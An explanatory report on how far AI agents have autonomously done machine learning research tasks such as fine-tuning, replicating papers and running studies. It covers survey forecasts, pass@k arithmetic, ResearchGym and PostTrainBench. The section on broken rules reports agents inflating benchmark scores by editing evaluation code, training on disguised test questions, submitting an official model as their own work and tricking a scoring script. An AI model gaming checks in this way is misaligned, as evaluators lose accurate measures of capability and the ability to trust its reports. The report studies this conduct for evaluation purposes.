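# Which machine learning research tasks AI systems have already done on their own, and how to check such claims

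## Three tasks that researchers were asked to forecast

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes. The research happens almost entirely on computers. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, trains a model, then measures and writes up the results. AI systems that can write and run code can attempt the same work. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they now assist with, or carry out alone, major parts of AI research and development.

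People care about whether AI can automate AI research partly because each improvement in AI could help AI make the next one. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about how soon it would come. To judge how far the automation has got, we need tasks specific enough that we can check claims to have done them, and a 2023 survey includes three.

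AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in October 2023. It collected answers from 2,778 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Their questions covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Three of the 39 are pieces of machine learning research:

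- Fine-tuning a model. The AI system gets a one-sentence description of the job. It has to download an existing open-source language model and train it further, so that the model does better on a benchmark measure fixed in advance.
- Replicating a paper. The system gets a study from a leading machine learning conference and has to replicate it to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, a programme in which researchers re-test published claims.
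- Running a study. The system gets a research question in one sentence. It has to conduct a study that would help to answer the question, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference to accept.

In all three cases the system must manage without any more input from humans.

### Models, benchmarks and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, where a piece is a word or part of a word. The weights start out random. A training program then feeds in text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. At each point, the program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to lower −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. After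 trillions of these predictions, the model can continue text fluently and has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. At this stage it is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce five more questions, because questions in exam papers are often followed by more questions.

Post-training makes the base model usable. It consists mainly of fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller body of chosen material. Often the procedure is the same as before, with examples of good answers in place of web text. Another method uses rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, so an outsider can do it to any model whose developer has released the weights.

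A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose the one-sentence request is to make a small model better at school mathematics, and the benchmark is 1,000 word problems with known answers. The model initially gets 300 right, a score of 30%. After fine-tuning on several thousand other problems with worked solutions, it gets 450 right, which raises its score to 45%.

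That rise is meaningful only if the 1,000 problems were kept out of the training material, which makes them a held-out test set. A model that has trained on the test problems can score close to 100% by repeating memorised answers and still fail on a new problem. Careful researchers also use a separate batch of problems, not the test set, to choose between versions of a model, because the best score among fifty versions is likely to be partly due to luck.

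Chance can also produce small gains. If the 1,000 problems are a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A rise of fifteen points is too large to be explained by chance, but a rise of one point may not be. The survey's wording sets no minimum, so anyone who applies it has to decide how large a rise counts as an improvement.

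A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools such as a terminal and a browser to fine-tune another model. An agent is a language model that uses such tools in a loop until it stops or runs out of budget. The software around the model, called the scaffold, contains the prompts, tools, memory and rules for restarting after a failure.

In the school mathematics example, the scaffold first sends the agent's model the one-sentence request and a description of the tools. The agent's model writes a command to download the small model. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the agent's model receives in the next round. The agent then writes a training script, which crashes because the processor runs out of memory. The scaffold returns the error message, and the agent writes a new script that handles fewer problems at a time. A run can go through hundreds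 of such rounds. A model that finishes the job with a good scaffold may get stuck with a bad one.

### The forecasts

The respondents as a group gave fine-tuning a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. For the other two tasks, the text of the January 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives 12 years for replicating a paper and 19 years for researching and writing one, or about 2035 and 2042 counting from 2023. The journal version shows these two dates only as points on a chart.

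Only six of the survey's 39 tasks had an even-odds date more than ten years away. They included replicating a paper (12 years), running a study (19 years), wiring a new house (17 years) and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years).

Interviews in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) suggest why fine-tuning might come so much sooner. The eight AI researchers and engineers interviewed rated writing code and debugging as easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results, and all eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation. Fine-tuning a model on request is mostly implementation, whereas a study also requires forming a hypothesis and interpreting the results.

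The dates in the survey by Grace and colleagues look more exact than they are. Each respondent saw four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Each estimate consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received fixed periods (10, 20 and 50 years) and said how likely the task was to be feasible by the end of each.

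The next step was to turn each set of three pairs into a continuous curve, which starts at zero and climbs towards one as the years pass. The survey team used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable parameters, and picked for each respondent the member of the family that came closest to the three points. Then they averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the task is feasible by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on through n respondents, the combined curve is

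F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls this the aggregate forecast. The even-odds date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half.

An average of this kind can describe an opinion that nobody holds. If one respondent thinks fine-tuning is 90% likely to be feasible by 2028 and another thinks it is 10% likely, their combined curve gives 50%. Respondents in the survey did disagree about this much. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed their answers on when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. For 2043, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 30% chance to a 90% chance.

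Adamczewski also points out that a curve with two parameters generally can't pass exactly through three points, so the fitted curve sometimes differs from what a respondent wrote. He found that this hardly changes the combined result. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changes it much more. In the six cases he compares, which concern whole occupations and human-level AI, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean for the early years and higher ones for the later years. He does not claim that either method is correct.

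The form of the question also had a large effect. People who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave systematically later forecasts than people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. When asked when machines will outperform humans at every task, one group put the even-odds point 34 years away and the other put it 17 years away. The published forecasts combine the two groups. Only 15% of those contacted took part, despite a $50 reward, so the respondents may not be representative. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found none that would matter much. They acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The order of the three tasks is probably more reliable than the dates.

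Since then, expectations have moved sharply earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, but still expected too little progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That is about fifteen years before the date by which the 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of producing a single acceptable paper. The forecast comes from one small group and relies on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up work at one company. There are no newer survey results to compare it with. AI Impacts repeated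 the survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

### What "feasible" means

All of these dates are for when a task becomes feasible. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs would need less than a year to build a system that does it. They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to build one.

The forecasts are about what a lab could build, so somebody may first do the task later than the forecast date, or never. If an agent fine-tunes a model under the stated conditions, fine-tuning was feasible by that day, and probably some months earlier, because the lab needed time to build the agent. A lack of demonstrations is much weaker evidence that a task is infeasible. Labs may have seen no profit in an agent that replicates conference papers, for example, or one may have built it without announcing it.

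Early success counts against a forecast if the forecast gave it very little probability by that date, and more so if this happens with several tasks. Early success alone does not prove the forecasters wrong, because someone who gives a task a 50% chance by 2028 will normally give it some smaller chance by 2026.

The definition also doesn't consider cost or how often the system succeeds, so a feasible task may be far from routine. A lab could spend a very large sum on a system that only fine-tunes models and fails nine times out of ten, and a respondent could still reasonably call the task feasible. Reports from 2026 that an agent has done one of the tasks describe a particular agent on a particular occasion, which can establish feasibility if what happened meets the task's conditions.

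### Recognising success

It can be hard to decide whether an AI system has done a task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went through 32 milestones from an earlier edition of the survey and called it "hard and subjective" to say when AI first achieved something, even though some of the milestones were fairly plain, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. The research tasks differ a good deal in how hard they are to judge.

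Researchers can measure the result of fine-tuning by running the benchmark on the model before and after, and a second person who repeats the measurement should get nearly the same scores. Disputes are then about how the agent obtained the score, for instance whether the test problems were in the training data. The agent can also score its own attempts as it works, so it can try a hundred training recipes on a separate set of problems and keep the best.

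A replication can be checked against the published result, but the two may agree only partly. The paper might report an accuracy of 45.2% where the agent obtains 43.9%. The agent might confirm four experiments out of six, or find that the new method beats the old one by only half the reported margin. Someone has to decide which results matter and how close they must be, preferably before the run. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because the agent may have made a mistake or the paper may be wrong. If the paper is wrong, failing to match it is the correct outcome.

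There is no score or answer key for the task of running a study. The survey's wording calls for judging both whether the study helps to answer the question and whether a leading conference could accept the paper. A well-written paper may get past reviewers even if a flaw in its code has made the main result meaningless, so submitting the paper tests only whether it is acceptable. Someone who knows the subject has to check the experiments as well as the text to find out whether the study helps to answer the question.

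## What it means to have done a task autonomously

Suppose a company announces that AI can now replicate machine learning papers. It might mean any of four things:

- Feasibility: a leading lab could build an agent that replicates a paper.
- A single success: an agent has replicated one.
- Reliability: an agent replicates a given paper nearly every time it tries.
- Generality: agents can replicate papers of this kind, whichever one somebody picks.

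Showing that an agent has done a task once takes the least evidence. One run is enough if outsiders can check the instructions, the log of the agent's actions and the result. That run also shows that the task is feasible. Without a success, the argument for feasibility has to be indirect, for example that agents can already do each part of the task separately. Showing reliability takes repeated runs on the same paper with the same setup, with failures counted. Showing generality takes runs on many papers, chosen without knowing how the agent will do on them.

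One verified replication does not show that an agent can replicate papers in general, because some papers are easier than others. The replicated paper may have small experiments, state every setting, and resemble work whose code is on the web. If a company tries many papers and announces only the one its agent replicated, that paper will usually be an easy one.

One success is also poor evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on a paper in only 5% of attempts may still succeed on its first. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that when the chance of success is low, a one-off success may help show whether a task is feasible but tells us little about a typical attempt.

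### What people can supply

The 2023 survey's tasks rule out further human input, but in practice people contribute something to every run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They note that automation can range from using AI as a source of hypotheses to having teams of AI researchers do everything. To judge a particular run, it helps to have a more specific list of what people may have supplied:

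- The question. Finding a question that is worth answering and possible to answer is a large part of research. All three of the survey's research tasks leave it to a person.
- The plan. A prompt may specify which method to try or which experiments to run. In a replication, the paper itself provides most of the plan.
- The code to start from. An agent may begin with an empty folder, or with working code that loads the data, trains an existing method and computes the score.
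- The scaffold. Its prompts may contain general advice, such as to check results before submitting them, or advice that helps with only one task.
- The choice among several runs. People may start ten runs and keep the best.
- Restarts. People may revive a run after a crash, extend its deadline or tell the agent to go on.
- The final edit. People may correct or polish a paper before anyone else reads it.

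Somebody has to pose the task and write the scaffold, so a usable definition of autonomy has to allow some human involvement. An agent has done a task autonomously if people supplied only what the task statement provides, plus anything they fixed before the run and would have used unchanged for any other task of the same sort. Whether an agent was autonomous therefore depends on how the task is stated. An agent that starts from working code may be fully autonomous, but it has done a smaller task than an agent that starts from a one-sentence description.

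A run that received help outside the definition still has value, but readers need to know about the help. Kapoor and colleagues kept a good record of the help given in a test outside machine learning. They had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold, and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The team counts only the lost login details against the agent, and acknowledges that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgment call. The team published the logs, so readers who disagree can do their own count.

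### Hard cases

Agents often stop before their time runs out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a note from the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents fine-tune small models. According to the note, people prompted an agent running on GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

Whether a message telling the agent to continue matters depends on what the person looked at before sending it. If the same message goes out every time the agent stops, a few lines of code could send it, as some scaffolds do. If the person reads the work first and says "continue" only when something is missing or wrong, the message reflects a judgment about the work, which is a human contribution. A report should mention the message either way, because even an automatic one means the agent doesn't decide when the work is good enough to stop.

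An agent does not meet the definition if its developers tuned its scaffold on the same task. They watch the agent fail, add a line to the prompt that steers it past the obstacle, and repeat until it succeeds. By then the prompts contain part of the solution, even if each line reads like general advice. Developers can avoid this by tuning on other tasks. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used three separate tasks to set their agent's prompts, time limits and memory handling, and did not tune on the five tasks they scored.

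Whether a restart counts as human help depends on the reason for it. Network failures and usage limits interrupt long runs, so Garikaparthi and colleagues wrote software that restores the saved conversation and lets the agent carry on. This gives the agent nothing it did not have before. But if a person restarts a run from scratch because the first attempt was going badly, they have judged that attempt and thrown it away, which amounts to choosing among runs.

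If a developer reports the best of twenty runs, a person chose the result, even though each run may have been autonomous. The exception is when the developer fixed the rule for choosing in advance and the rule uses only information the agent had, such as scores on a separate set of problems. The twenty runs then count as one autonomous attempt that cost twenty times as much as a single run, and the developer should report that cost.

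### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let *p* be the chance that an agent succeeds on a given task in one try. Suppose it makes *k* independent tries, meaning that the outcome of one has no influence on the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that all of them succeed is *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10,

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 and 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001.

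An agent that fails four times out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about one chance in ten million of succeeding every time.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Which one matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. In a fixed-score task, a program can check ten attempts and discard nine bad ones, so one success is enough. If an expert needs several days to tell a good study from a bad one, ten attempts that include two good ones may be of little use. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced pass^k, draws a similar distinction between writing code that automatic tests can check and serving customers, where every attempt has to go well.

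Since *p* is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. *τ-bench* takes every possible group of *k* runs and calculates the fraction with at least one success, which estimates pass@k, and the fraction with only successes, which estimates pass^k. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of ten. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Twenty of these groups contain no successes, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100/120, or 83%. Four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%.

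The formulas with *p* apply to a single task. Using an agent's average score over many tasks as *p* can give badly wrong results because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two agents each average 20% over ten tasks. The first has a 20% chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on two tasks and always fails on the other eight. After ten tries at each task, the first agent will probably have solved about nine of the ten at least once, and none of them every time. The second will have solved the same two tasks every time and none of the others.

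The average of *p*ᵏ is at least as large as the *k*-th power of the average *p*. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this inequality to detect repeated tries that do not share one success rate. Assuming a common *p* therefore makes an agent look less consistent than it is and retrying look more useful than it is.

The difference is large in real results. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded on the retail customer service tasks of *τ-bench* 61% of the time in one try and 25% of the time in all eight tries. If every task had a *p* of 0.61, the second figure would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. The pattern is similar on *CORE-Bench* (2024), in which agents reproduce published results using the original code. Its GPT-4o agent succeeded on 22% of the tasks in their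 hardest version in one try and on 9% in all three. If every task had the same *p*, the second figure would be about 1%.

Few evaluations of long research tasks provide such figures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many publications that report a success rate from a single run. Cost is one reason. *Transect* (2026) points out that long evaluations are so expensive that evaluators can afford few repetitions, which leaves their final scores vulnerable to chance.

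### ResearchGym: one success in fifteen runs

Garikaparthi and colleagues published ResearchGym in February 2026. They started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had selected for special mention in 2025. A language model extracted facts about each paper, such as whether its code was public and how much computing it needed. Filters on those facts cut the list to 90, and the team picked five by hand. The five papers deal with:

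- teaching an image classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones
- splitting materials science text into pieces for a language model
- matching images with text when the search queries are unusual
- explaining which parts of a series of measurements led a model to its prediction
- choosing which past experiences a system should learn from when it learns by trial and error.

The team removed the new method from each paper's code and kept the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts. The agent then had to invent a method that scored higher than the best older one. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on a different dataset or in a different setting.

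An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each of five tasks three times. Each run had up to 12 hours on one graphics processor and $10 to spend on the model. One of the fifteen runs beat the best older method on its task's main sub-task. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and a sub-task counted as completed if the agent produced any valid result.

The successful run was on the task about explaining predictions. The original paper was a "spotlight" at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The script scores a method by overwriting the measurements that the method marks as most important and recording how much the model's prediction changes. The agent's method scored higher than the paper's when the script overwrote those measurements with average values (0.589 to 0.463) and lower when it overwrote them with zeros (0.525 to 0.602). The agent's method won on the target,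 the average of the two scores, by 0.557 to 0.533, but the run completed only 14.3% of its sub-tasks.

The agent's method uses what separates the predicted category from the runner-up, smooths the result over time and sets negative values to zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues found no earlier work that combined these exact steps, although related methods appeared in late 2025. They note that setting negative values to zero directly optimises the score, and that the method may have less theory behind it than the paper's. The agent ran the scoring script repeatedly as it worked, and its score on the first measure rose from 0.126 to 0.589 in just over an hour.

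This is good evidence of a single success, at a task in which people supplied the question, working code and an automatic score. It is weak evidence of reliability, because the other two runs on the same task scored 0.357 and 0.180 on the first measure, below the best older method's 0.448. It is also weak evidence of generality, because all twelve runs on the other four tasks failed. But three runs per task are too few to measure success rates well. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each run would fail all three 51% of the time. The team also chose tasks with cheap experiments and automatic scores, so even success on all five would leave much of machine learning research untested.

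Later models have overtaken GPT-5 and the two other models that Garikaparthi and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Those two ran in their developers' own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and each had one attempt at each task, with twice the time and money. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 43.2% of the sub-tasks and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6%, but neither matched the original paper's overall score on any task.

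### When a failure counts against ability

An agent can fail because the model lacks the ability or because the people running it did not get the best out of it. Elicitation means getting the best performance from a model through its scaffold, prompts and budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites evidence that models which fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation. It also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that elicitation mattered much more than the model version on certain agent tasks.

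Some failures have little to do with research. In one extra ResearchGym run on the task about explaining predictions, the agent produced valid results for the main dataset, but the scoring script rejected them as incomplete because the files were in the wrong folders. Anyone who looked only at the score would think the agent had failed to find a working method.

Garikaparthi and colleagues ran several checks that make their negative results more informative. They put each paper's method back into the code and got close to the published scores, so the tasks were possible in that environment. They gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. In other runs, they gave the agent a short description of the original paper's main idea. None of these runs matched the paper's overall score either, which suggests that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle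 than having one. More elicitation effort does not always help. When the agent was given a tool for running experiments in parallel, it mismanaged the jobs and completed only 11.2% of the sub-tasks. The team still regards its results as a likely lower bound on what is achievable.

The choice of model can also make a failure uninformative. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tests with a second model and scaffold to check for poor elicitation. They also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the public version fails at a research task, this reveals little about what Anthropic could do with an unrestricted version.

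Before a failure counts against a model's ability, a report of it should therefore include:

- evidence that the task is possible in the same environment and within the same limits, such as a person's success or a known solution that works there
- the name of the model, and whether its developer has restricted it for this kind of work
- evidence that the scaffold works with this model on other long tasks, preferably with a trial of a second scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs, and theirs exposed several faults before the main test
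- the budget, how much of it the agent used, and whether a larger one helped
- the results of several runs
- an account from someone who read the logs of where the agent went wrong, which separates bad research decisions from broken tools, blocked logins and misplaced files.

When a model fails a task, its defenders can always say a better scaffold would have worked. That objection is reasonable when they can name something specific the evaluators didn't try. It gets weaker as evaluators try more models, scaffolds and budgets and see the same mistakes each time.

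Even a well-documented failure is mainly evidence about the models tested and the effort put in. It is much weaker evidence that a task is infeasible in the 2023 survey's sense, because a 12-hour run with a $10 budget is far less effort than most of a year's work by a leading lab.

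## Fine-tuning a language model

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to manage fine-tuning years before the other two research tasks, and the evidence of success is also strongest there. But people use the word for jobs of very different sizes:

- Raising one score. Someone names a small open model and a benchmark, and the agent trains the model to do better on that benchmark. It doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else.
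- Making a general assistant. A base model has to learn to follow instructions, hold a conversation, write code and use tools. Training that improves one of these can damage another, and no single benchmark covers them all.
- Post-training a product. A company prepares a model for release, using its own data and the recipes it developed for earlier models. The model has to be safe and affordable to run as well as useful.

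The survey covered only the task of raising one score. Most of the published evidence is also about that task, but the best-known company claim is about a product.

### The steps of a run

An agent that fine-tunes a model has to find training data, format it, choose a training method, launch the training, evaluate the result and decide what to change. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of one such run. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had to train Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model with about four billion weights, for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. It had ten hours and one H100, a powerful graphics processor for data centres.

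The agent first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any exercise that defined a function with the same name as one in HumanEval. Formatting also affects the score, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but still fail if its answer isn't in the format the scoring script requires.

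The agent chose ordinary fine-tuning on examples with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a *d* × *d* matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (*d* × *r*) and A (*r* × *d*), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. With *d* = 2,560 and *r* = 16, training adjusts 81,920 numbers instead of about 6.6 million.

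The agent first tried to make two passes over about 203,000 examples, but the training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. A short timing test beforehand could have saved more than half of the agent's ten hours. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. The trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and a last round of training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. Using Claude for the whole run cost $4.62.

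A person can take over some of these steps. In *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a set-up in which Claude fine-tunes a model after a one-sentence request. Claude checks the data, picks the hardware and configures the training, and one example cost about thirty cents. But the sample request specifies the model, the dataset and the number of passes over the data, so a person has already made several of the main choices.

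### PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues gave each agent 28 jobs, one for every pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, where the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. For each job, the agent had ten hours on one H100, unrestricted internet access and a script that computed the benchmark score. It got no training code, data or suggested settings. The rules banned training on the test questions, altering the scoring script and starting from any model other than the one named.

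The most advanced agents did all 28 jobs three times, and the rest did them once. In the March 2026 paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The table gives its scores as percentages, averaged over the four base models. "With examples" means the untrained base model's prompt included a few solved problems. "Official version" means the assistant that the base model's developer made from it.

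| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Opus 4.6 agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
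| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

To get the weighted average, Rank and colleagues gave each benchmark a weight proportional to 1 / (official score − base score). A point on AIME, where the official versions gain 27.5 points, therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, where they gain 83.5. These weights have a convenient consequence. Divide the agent's gain over the base model by the official version's gain, and you get the share of the gap that the agent recovered. On the weighted average, this share equals the plain mean of the seven separate shares. For the Opus 4.6 agent it is

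(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 36%.

The agent recovered 89% of the gap on BFCL, 61% on GPQA and between 9% and 31% on each of the other five benchmarks. The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the questions are multiple choice and random guessing gets 25%. The base models scored below that because they often failed to answer in the required form, so an agent could recover most of the gap just by teaching them to answer with a letter. BFCL and GPQA together account for 60% of the Opus 4.6 agent's total gain.

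The comparison with base models given examples is even more awkward, because they reached 18.1% without any training. The Opus 4.6 agent's lead of about five points over them comes entirely from BFCL. If we drop BFCL and rescale the other weights, the untrained models come out slightly ahead, 19.4% to 18.9%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think reaching 50% will probably take harder methods, such as training on the output of stronger models or training with rewards.

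Some results are harder to attribute to formatting. An agent running on GPT-5.2 raised the average on GSM8K to 55.9%, compared with 45.0% for the base models when given examples, and its three runs had similar results. Other results varied widely, such as the same agent's average of 52.5% on BFCL, which has a standard deviation of about 41 points.

All the agents relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples. They rewrote their training scripts, sometimes up to ten times, but nearly always to change the data or settings rather than the method. Only agents running on Claude models trained with rewards, and only as a second stage. The scaffold could also matter a lot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in its developer's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one.

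Newer agents have done better. The best agent in the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML in 2026 scored 27.9%. The changelog on the PostTrainBench website shows Claude Opus 4.7 taking first place on 24 April 2026. In July, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gave scores on a variant called PostTrainBench Lite: 38.8% for GPT-5.5, 50.3% for the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.5% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. The GPT-5.6 scores are close to the 51.1% that the official versions score on the full benchmark, but the announcement doesn't explain how Lite differs, so the scores may not be comparable.

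Many agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. The leaderboard therefore lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 twice each, once for the agent on its own and once for runs in which a person prompted it to continue.

### How agents broke the rules

In early trials, one agent rewrote part of the evaluation software to inflate its score, and another downloaded a model already trained as an assistant instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues responded by making the rules more explicit and adding a judge, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex. The judge read the code from each run and decided separately whether the run had used forbidden data and whether it had used forbidden models. It was instructed to treat unclear cases of overlap with the test data as forbidden.

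Among the agents that the team added later, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination, spread over five agents. The methods varied:

- An agent running on MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. A comment in its code said that the aim was to overfit to the benchmark.
- An agent running on Kimi K2.5 put HumanEval problems into its training script and labelled them as synthetic examples.
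- The Opus 4.6 agent copied HumanEval problems and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data aimed at those failures.
- In another run, the Opus 4.6 agent used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. An agent can do this without knowing it.

The Opus 4.6 agent had the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no flags. So agents could get most of the way to the top score without any violation that the judge detected.

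Agents also broke rules that had nothing to do with test data. After several failed attempts at training, the Kimi K2.5 agent submitted the official assistant version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work. A GPT-5.1 Codex Max agent noted early in a run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see by then.

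A flagged run received the base model's score, which counts as no improvement, so an agent's average reflects both its skill and how well it followed the rules. Missed violations make an agent look more skilled than it is, and false alarms make it look less skilled. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that both can happen. The judge's instructions also covered only data and models. In one run, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro changed its model's configuration to trick the scoring script into using a different conversation format, and said so in its final message. According to the website, the team later repeated runs for five agents that had edited the format.

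Agents could also run the scoring script on the real benchmark as often as they liked, so they could use the test to choose between versions of a model. This inflates scores slightly even if no test question enters the training data.

### From one score to a useful assistant

In three cases, an agent's model beat the official version. The GPT-5.1 Codex Max agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's official version. That score needs a closer check than most, because this agent repeatedly broke the rules on BFCL, where the public "train" file contains the test questions. Also on BFCL, an agent got SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version. On GPQA, an agent got Gemma-3-4B to 33%, against 31% for the official version, but the difference could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points on 448 questions.

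Even the clear wins don't show that an agent can make a better assistant than Google can, because Google was training one model for many uses while the agent was training for one benchmark. PostTrainBench has each agent produce 28 specialised models and scores each model only on its own speciality, so a model that got better at calling functions but could no longer hold a conversation would not lose any points. The official versions also took far more computing time, and the benchmark has no baseline from a human team doing the same jobs within ten hours on one processor.

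An experiment in AI Village, a project in which agents work together in public, was closer to the job of making a general assistant. Tekofsky's *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) describes how agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 set out to fine-tune a leader for themselves. They used LoRA through Tinker, an online service for training open models. The GPT and Claude agents did most of the work at first, and they chose a model too small to find its way around the Village. The organisers then asked them to stop and suggested the most capable model available, another copy of Kimi K2.6.

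The title of Tekofsky's account calls the result "a barking simpleton". According to AI Digest, which runs the Village, the leader opened the project's live web page and got stuck watching its own screen. It then described itself in the group chat as if it were another agent that needed a restart.

The agents could evidently run the training, but a person corrected their most important decision, so the run was not autonomous by the definition used here. We also can't tell from an anecdote about the leader's behaviour whether the fine-tuning improved Kimi K2.6 or damaged it. To find out, we would need results from the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning.

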